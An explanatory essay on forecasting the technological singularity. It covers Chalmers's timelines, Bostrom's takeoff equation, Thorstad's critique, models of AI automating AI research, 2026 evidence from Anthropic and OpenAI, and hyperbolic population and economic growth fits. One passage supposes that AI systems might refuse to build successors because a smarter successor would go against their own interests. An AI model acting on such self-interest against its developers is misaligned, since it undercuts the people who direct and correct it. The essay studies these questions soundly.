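Chalmers also relies on speed in case intelligence levels off. In 2012 he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years, and argued that it would come close to superintelligence. The being would have to work roughly 160 million times faster than the project did, and it would still have to wait for physical experiments.

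### His own estimates, and AI in 2026

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but that it was more likely than not before 2100. His even-odds date was therefore probably between 2040 and 2100, later than Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates.

Chalmers rejected hardware extrapolation because he thought, based on the history of AI, that software was the bigger bottleneck. Researchers had to find the right algorithms, and in his view nobody had come close. Researchers had repeatedly announced a promising method and then found it harder than expected, whether they were writing programs by hand, training networks or evolving them. He considered many of the optimistic predictions reasonable when people made them, but took their failure as a reason for caution about new ones.

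Chalmers gives hardware a much larger role in his account of the next breakthrough, the image-recognition network of 2012. He told the podcast Why Is This Happening? that "the big difference was computational power". At least one of the right algorithms, backpropagation, was already known in 2010. He was still right that hardware trends were not enough to predict a date, because nobody knew how much computing power backpropagation needed.

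Chalmers gave no year in his later interviews. ArtsJournal's *When The Machines Get Smarter Than We Are, Things Will Change* (2019) quotes him saying that human-level AI would have powers equal to ours at first and "before long much greater than our own". In the 2026 interview he said that as a student he would have thought human-level AI might take a hundred years, and that the past 15 years had gone much faster than he expected. He now thought AI systems were at least as good as the average person at many things, including mathematics, coding, writing and philosophy. He had no doubt that AI would eventually match or surpass the best humans at many of these.

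Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but one can reasonably argue that AI had reached that level by 2026, by the standard he used in 2010. If it had, the decades he allowed for AI+ have already begun. The argument is not conclusive, because a machine can be far better than people at one task and worse than average at another, and Chalmers did not specify how to combine such uneven abilities into a single level.

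The start of an intelligence explosion is just as hard to identify. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that experts disagreed, arguing that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. But Chalmers's argument requires only that each system design a more intelligent successor, not that it learn while in use or alter itself. He also allowed that the process could in principle begin with a system that was below human level overall but good at designing AI. An explosion might therefore start before everyone agrees that human-level AI exists.

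Chalmers's estimate of better than even odds by 2100 applies only to human-level AI. Superintelligence must be less likely by any given date, because it also requires the later steps to succeed. Suppose someone is 90% sure that people will be able to build AI within centuries, 80% sure that AI would lead to AI+, 70% sure that AI+ would lead to superintelligence, and 80% sure that no defeater will intervene. Multiplying these gives about a 40% chance of superintelligence within that time. Chalmers did not put numbers on the later steps, though he thought there was at least an initial case that several important abilities would grow explosively if nothing intervened.

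### Hanson on ordinary growth and the meaning of "soon"

Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but thought it too weak to be interesting. Civilization's mental abilities have long been growing. For many tasks, he argued, people today are as far beyond their ancestors of 100,000 years ago as those ancestors were beyond a mouse. Average IQ scores have also risen by about three points a decade. If these trends continue and growth speeds up again, we could expect superintelligence within a few centuries without any special argument about machines designing machines.

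Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. Economic and cultural growth is more powerful, but it took about 100,000 years to produce the increase Hanson described, and Chalmers saw no argument that it would do so again within centuries. This is not entirely fair to Hanson, who had pointed out that growth sped up sharply with farming and again with industry. But a third acceleration would need a cause, and machines that design better machines are an obvious candidate. The two explanations may therefore be less separate than Hanson suggested.

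Hanson also used a different measure, the total capability of a civilization, because curing diseases and ending poverty depend on it. By this measure, which is broader than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the date of a singularity would depend on economic growth as much as on AI research.

In a later blog post, *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson argued that "soon" means little unless it is compared with another process. A patient who will "soon" die of cancer cares whether death will come before a cure, or before the children have grown up. If the disease progressed ten times faster but medicine and everything else progressed a hundred times faster, the patient might be better off. Similarly, if the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000, but all of society speeds up together, each generation might still be only slightly more capable than the one before. People could then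 manage conflicts between generations much as they always have.

Hanson therefore suspected that Chalmers was thinking of a sudden local takeoff, in which one machine overtakes everyone else. Chalmers's time limits do not require this. But his argument for the speed of the last step assumes that AI+ thinks much faster than people do, which suggests uneven change, because human lifespans, elections and court cases would not automatically speed up with it. Two decades between AI and AI+ might be long enough for a country to pass new laws but too short for a generation trained for other work to retire.

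### Are the levels clear enough to date?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized the argument after hearing Chalmers present it in New York. He said that Chalmers had not defined AI, AI+ or AI++, had given no positive reasons for the three steps, and had extrapolated from computing power without understanding what causes intelligence. He also thought the exception for defeaters made the argument nearly empty, since it amounted to saying that something will happen unless something prevents it.

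In his published paper, Chalmers answers much of this by defining the three levels, giving reasons for each step and rejecting hardware extrapolation. His definitions are still hard to apply, because no test shows whether a machine is as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers also acknowledges that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit ordinary judgments about intelligence.

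Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, for which any improvement brings at least a proportionate improvement in the ability to create systems that can do the same thing. Other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, must also improve along with the first. If both conditions hold, these abilities will grow explosively. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too centered on humans. In 2012 Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

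This version makes the argument easier to test, because programming ability is easier to measure than intelligence. It also allows different abilities to take off at different times. Chalmers thought the correlation was more plausible for science than for happiness, and programming ability might explode while wisdom or diplomacy improved far less. A forecast would then need a separate date for each ability.

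### A deadline people can lift

Chalmers defines defeaters as things that stop a system from using an ability it already has. Pigliucci's complaint about them would be decisive if the term covered everything that might prevent superintelligence, but it doesn't. A nuclear war that destroyed the computer industry would be a defeater. If intelligence turned out to have a ceiling just above the human level, that would refute Chalmers's argument rather than count as a defeater. Chalmers admits that the distinction is unclear for shortages of energy or money, which might either remove an ability or only prevent its use.

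Chalmers considered people's choices the most likely defeater. People might lose interest in building more intelligent systems, or governments might use laws, funding or military force to prevent their development. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would probably not block AI, because another country might then build it first. He doubted that prevention could last indefinitely.

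Prevention has since gained support from people who take an intelligence explosion seriously but think it unlikely. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord said that AI improving itself would probably not cause an explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but he still favored a moratorium on superintelligence. Chalmers's deadline would not apply while an effective moratorium lasted, even if all his claims about intelligence are correct.

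AI systems might also decline to build their successors. Developers could design them that way, or the systems could conclude that a more intelligent successor would be against their own interests. Chalmers notes that a single AI+ determined to create something more intelligent could restart the process if it came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to stop it, and superintelligence might never follow.

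## How long would it take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence?

Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human-level AI but did not calculate how long the steps would take. Bostrom's 2014 book gives an equation for estimating the time, in months or years, from assumptions about AI research. In his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. His critics mostly dispute his assumption that AI gets easier to improve as it gets better, and AI companies published relevant data in 2026.

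### Effort divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom's equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation is true by definition, so any forecast has to come from assumptions about how optimization power and recalcitrance change.

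At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Ordinary companies are very far from that point. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, uses Google as an example. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on web searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time. Google would then make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

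Bostrom's own figures follow from three assumptions:

1. Intelligence, I, equals 1 at the crossover, when the system's effort matches the effort from outside. Outside effort stays at 1 and the system's own effort equals I, so total effort is 1 + I.
2. Before the crossover, constant outside effort doubled the system's abilities every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units of intelligence as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I.
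3. Recalcitrance keeps falling in this way after the crossover. Dividing effort by recalcitrance then gives dI/dt = a·I(1 + I), where a = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month.

The solution is I/(1 + I) = ½·e^(at), with t in months since the crossover. Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.97 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months, when the old trend would have completed a single doubling. The book gives these times as 7.5, 17.9 and 18 months.

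The following table keeps the same effort and the same speed at the crossover, and changes only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | First doubling | Thousandfold rise | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 18 months | infinite at 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years | nearly linear |

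The cases differ by a factor of two in the time to the first doubling, but by a factor of more than a thousand in the time to a thousandfold rise. Even exponential growth need not be an explosion. CITP points out that computing power grew about 60% a year for several decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in all, without fundamentally changing human existence.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. An AI that could read well might quickly absorb everything on the internet, its developers could buy much more hardware, or one missing insight might suddenly make everything else work. A participant in the reading group objected that developers would probably use up such easy gains before reaching human level. Companies have largely done so, training language models on much of the internet's text and buying chips by the hundred thousand while the models were still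 well below human level at many tasks.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow as fast, and for as long, as Bostrom's and Chalmers's arguments require.

He first argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. Very few quantities have ever done this, so the prediction needs strong evidence, not just a showing that such growth is possible. That demand is reasonable for a thousandfold rise in 18 months, but less so for two or three quick doublings, which many technologies have managed.

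Thorstad argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, as people fishing in a pond first catch the fish near the surface. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but crop yields grew more slowly. AI researchers might handle a growing mass of knowledge better than people do, but they too would have only the harder ideas left to find.

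Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process a thousand times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole process runs slightly less than ten times as fast. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power plants, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip makes it harder to cool. These obstacles apply mainly to hardware, so it remains unclear how far AI could improve through better software on existing chips.

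Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 study by the computer scientist Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, a gain that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another, as with Elo ratings in chess. The relevant scale for an intelligence explosion is how much useful research the improved system can do.

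Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis, the example of Turing and his computer. A single observation from the first years of computing, when hardly anyone had looked for improvements, is poor evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. The example also depends on equating intelligence with the ability to design things, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. These objections remove most of the support for the thesis but do not show that it is false.

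### Did chips get harder to improve?

Bostrom justified his assumption that recalcitrance falls by pointing to Moore's law combined with progress in software. He supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled computers' abilities every 18 months. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as much research for each doubling under Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's model would therefore not produce even exponential growth.

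Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion does not follow for hardware. The eighteenfold figure is for the research needed per doubling, while recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed per unit. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. A doubling from the 2014 level therefore adds about three million times as many transistors as a doubling from the 1971 level, for 18 times the research, so the research needed per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom assumed a faster fall, with recalcitrance proportional to I^(−1) instead of I^(−0.81). With the slower fall, his equation reaches infinity in about 23 months instead of 18.

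Thorstad's other point, that transistors are not intelligence, is a more serious difficulty. If every doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, then the recalcitrance of intelligence really did rise eighteenfold. If intelligence instead grows as some power of hardware, growth in the model still accelerates as long as a millionfold increase in hardware makes a system more than about 15 times as intelligent. We cannot tell from the history of chips which assumption is closer to the truth, because those chips did not do the research that improved them.

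### Waiting for experiments

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence alone cannot solve problems, and he calls the belief that it can "thinkism". He says nobody can work out how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years, however clever the experimenter is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly accepts that computer simulations can help, but researchers must check them against the real thing, which also takes time. He expects that if a smarter-than-human AI appeared in 2045, not much would happen the next day.

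Kelly's argument is strong against Kurzweil's medical nanorobots and any takeoff that depends on new factories. It is weaker against an AI that improves its own software, because the experiments this requires run on computers, and many finish within hours or days.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops by how long each takes. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. New software can be used almost immediately, a new chip design must first be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. An explosion could therefore begin in software while hardware improved at close to its usual pace. The strength of Kelly's objection would then depend on how many experiments existing computers can run.

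### Accelerating despite diminishing returns

Economists often describe research with an equation that includes Thorstad's fishing pond:

A'/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and A'/A is its growth rate. L is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises whenever β is above zero.

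The result changes if AI does the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Choosing units so that L = A gives

A'/A = A^(λ − β)

Growth now accelerates if λ is greater than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. It is exponential if the two are equal and slows down if β is greater. Bostrom's 18-month scenario corresponds to λ − β = 1, which in practice means ideas do not get harder to find at all. Thorstad acknowledges that several defenders of an intelligence explosion already build diminishing returns into their models, but he replies that they still have to show the returns diminish slowly enough.

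The difference between λ and β also determines the pace. The next table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took one year.

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years |
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 13.9 years |

In the equation, the sign of λ − β determines whether progress leads to a singularity or slows down. Over the first decade, the outcome varies much more gradually with λ − β, so someone who is unsure whether it is slightly above or slightly below zero can still expect rapid progress.

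The ratio λ/β is usually easier to estimate from past data than each exponent is. The chip figures imply a ratio of about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Estimates for software are lower. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, the research group that produced *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, used a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60% likely that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. Their range includes both a slowdown and a very sharp acceleration, so the data available in 2025 did not settle which would happen.

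### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The equation above leaves out the computers researchers use to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes them. In this model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. Ten times as much labor with the same compute therefore gives 3.5 times as much progress.

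This makes a software-only explosion harder to achieve. If compute stays fixed, only the labor exponent matters, and λ falls to 55% of its original value. Growth then accelerates only if the original ratio λ/β is above about 1.8, so a ratio of 1.2, measured while labor and compute were growing together, would not be enough.

The model may be too generous, because it lets labor replace compute indefinitely, though at a worsening rate. There may be a point beyond which more researchers are useless without more computers. The model may also be too strict, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labor and compute replace each other, using data from four leading AI companies. When they counted total research compute, they found that labor could readily replace it. When they accounted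 for the fact that realistic experiments need more compute as the best models grow, they found that each was of little use without the other. Which result is right depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models.

The sources of past AI progress also matter for forecasting this step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. To separate the sources of such gains, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient (about 3.6 doublings), and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient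 (about 1.9 doublings). AI systems can filter and write training data as well as invent algorithms, so they might speed up both kinds of progress, but a forecast that considers only new algorithms leaves out most of the past gains. The models in this experiment were thousands of times smaller than leading ones, for which the proportions may differ.

These results make Bostrom's 18 months look like an extreme case and leave a takeoff of several years quite possible. After reviewing the philosophical criticism, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly finds the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

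### How much AI research does AI do?

A feedback loop needs AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of types. Claude investigated how the staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The title says that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, which means that it did most of a task from a general instruction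 while people only supervised. Claude did at least a collaborator's share in more than 90% of the work, but worked with full autonomy in none of it.

The rise in six months is striking, although a Claude model did the grading and may misjudge Claude's contribution. The figure also does not measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% took no time and everything else continued at its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking its results.

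In research, choosing what to try next may be harder to automate than carrying it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that Claude was becoming a better research partner, but agreement with researchers doesn't show that it can choose better than they do.

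A better test is whether progress has sped up, and whether AI caused it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to the company's internal data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to Davidson's summary, *Updates from METR report* (2026), the evaluators found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and they guessed that AI was the main cause.

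Davidson splits the feedback loop into three links and asks what the findings imply for each:

- **Better AI supplies more research labor.** He now thinks this link much stronger than he did. The amount of useful labor grew quickly while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.
- **More labor produces more research, despite limited compute.** He thinks this slightly more likely than before. Progress doubled although growth in training compute did not speed up, which counts against the view that extra labor is almost useless without extra compute. It does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace.
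- **More research produces better AI.** He raises his estimate a little, because some of the speed-up apparently came from progress becoming easier to make.

He concludes that accelerating growth has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way".

Tadepalli disputes the evaluators' estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, which also contribute to the results. If labor and research compute rose in the same proportion, labor would account for 55% of their joint effect, and so for only 44% of the total speed-up. This also weakens Davidson's inference about his second link, which depends on compute for experiments. That compute may have grown faster than before even if compute for training models did not. However, Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives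 rather than on a measurement of what it did.

AI may also have had little to do with the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of notes begun in 2024, compares companies' progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and neither company sped up twice. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later, and in 2024 hardly anyone credited OpenAI's jump to AI assistants, which were not yet good enough. Epoch AI likewise finds that the general acceleration coincided with reasoning models, and that one of its four measures shows no acceleration.

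The shape of the curve somewhat supports this explanation. A one-time improvement in training would produce a single shift to a steeper straight line, whereas a feedback loop should make the line keep bending upward. But Anthropic's change was only about a year old in late 2026, too recent for such a bend to show clearly.

### The sudden fall in loss

OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then at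 a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

This is good evidence that OpenAI became much better at pretraining in 2026, but it doesn't show why. AI systems might have found better methods, but human discoveries, more computing power or better data could have produced the same curve. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. On this account, the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated human research, and the company could quickly use its idle computing power for the next models. The ratio of seven would then exaggerate the change, because the slow period includes the two years of failure.

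Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, because a company can make large advances that its loss curve doesn't show. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in December and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

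In 2026 the reverse seems to have happened. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better does not always get proportionately better results when it has time to reason. If they are right, the sevenfold change in loss corresponds to a much smaller change in the models' capabilities, which determine how much research they contribute to the next generation.

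The two explanations of the loss curve lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If AI research is driving the improvement, the fast decline should continue even when the company adds little computing power.

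## Can a date be read from long-run population and economic growth?

Kurzweil and Bostrom started from computers, but other forecasters have looked for a date in much older records of population and economic output. For thousands of years, the growth rates of both rose as they became larger, and a curve fitted to this pattern reaches infinity at a specific date. The best-known of these dates passed in November 2026.

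### The population "doomsday" of 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. At t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The curve fits the 24 estimates to within about 7%. The doubling time is about half the time remaining until that date, so it is 34 years in 1960 and between five and six years in 2016.

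The exact day was a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population (UN estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
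| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

For more than thirty years, the formula slightly underestimated population. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population still exceeded the formula's estimate in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. By 2020, the formula gave more than three times the actual population. The margin of error does not explain the gap, because moving the predicted date 5.5 years later still gives about 15 billion people in 2020.

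Von Foerster and colleagues' formula fails in both directions. It takes the population from 3 billion at their last data point to infinity in 2026, and it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They thought they were extrapolating only a little, since 2026 was just 4% further from the year 0 than their last data point. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

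### Why growth sped up, and what stopped it

In most species, crowding makes individuals compete for food, so growth slows as numbers rise. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and work together against natural dangers. A larger human population might therefore grow at a higher percentage rate.

The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation in 1993. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, summarize his model, which has three main assumptions:

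1. Output depends on the number of people and on their technology.
2. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer people.
3. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population.

It follows that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so its growth curve is a hyperbola. Kremer found roughly this relationship in population estimates going back a million years. His model also fits what happened after rising seas cut regions off from one another. Technology advanced fastest in the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

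The second assumption then stopped being true. As living standards rose, people had fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, when the formula implied growth of 14% a year. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

Von Foerster and colleagues had called for almost exactly this. They wanted to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family, but expected that to be extremely difficult and mentioned laws and heavy taxes as possible ways to do it. In most countries, people made the change by choice. The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks the prediction was tongue-in-cheek. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026), he argues that von Foerster wanted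 to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and to persuade people to act on population growth.

### Later fits and their dates

Johansen and Sornette, who had studied stock market crashes, fitted a similar curve to population data up to 1998 and to two stock indexes. The curve reached its singularity in 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P. They then added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. This reduced the error for population about fourfold and moved the date to 2056. After repeating the fit with a few data points added or removed, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

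That margin covers changes in the data but not in the formula. The curves without oscillations all give later dates, as does a second solution with oscillations, which gives 2079. Their fit to world economic output was satisfactory whether they set the date at 2040, 2050 or 2060. With a more elaborate formula for the Dow, they projected an index of 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow was near 30,000 at the end of 2020 and near 48,000 at the end of 2025.

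Johansen and Sornette interpreted the date as the time of an abrupt change in how humanity develops, not as a time when anything would become infinite. They treated the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as the start of that change. This makes the date very hard to refute, since both faster and slower growth would count as evidence for it.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three eras of steady exponential growth instead of a hyperbola. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each new era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would make output double every one to three weeks, and Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that such an era might begin within a century.

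His model has no date at which output becomes infinite. But the estimate for the next era rests on only two earlier transitions, and the fitted doubling time for industry is shorter than any the world economy has sustained. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

In a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Big History*, the historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev analyzed two lists of milestones, Modis's and one that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently. In both, the number of milestones per unit of time followed a hyperbola almost perfectly, with a singularity around 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev expected development to begin slowing around then instead of exploding. The close fit is weak evidence for either outcome, because such lists are biased toward recent events.

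### Roodman's random-growth model

The economist David Roodman examined whether explosive growth follows from ordinary economic theory. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose each generation adds as many units to every input as the economy produces in a year at the start of that generation:

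- In the first generation every input doubles. Twice as much labor, capital and skill doubles output, and twice as good technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4.
- In the second generation every input grows by 4, from 2 to 6. Each has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36.
- In the third every input grows by 36, from 6 to 42, and output rises 49-fold.

Standard growth models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society becomes. They therefore assume steady growth rather than explain it.

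*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) bases its forecast on estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In its model, growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks such as plagues and wars can cause departures from that trend. The fitted model makes an infinite economy practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make this outcome merely possible.

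That range assumes the model is correct. The date moves when Roodman changes the data:

| Data | Median date of the explosion |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, with a figure for each decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, with a figure for each year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
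| Another economist's output estimates, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

For output per person the model fails altogether. Its typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

With data up to 2000, Roodman's preferred series put the explosion 31 years away, in 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved the date 16 years later, to 2047, which was still 28 years away. Roodman found that growth had been slower since 1990 than the model would predict from earlier history, and that growth in the nineteenth century had been unusually fast.

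Growth since 2019 has fallen further behind. A simple curve that Roodman drew through the same data, without the random shocks, implies that world output would rise by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026. The actual rise is roughly a fifth, according to the International Monetary Fund's figures and forecasts. The curve also implies growth of more than 8% a year by 2026, compared with an actual rate of about 3%. The pandemic explains only a small part of the gap.

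Roodman concluded that an economy able to improve its own technology is unstable and might grow explosively or collapse, and he did not treat 2047 as a forecast of infinite output. In one simulation that included natural resources that growth uses up, output shot upward and then fell to almost nothing.

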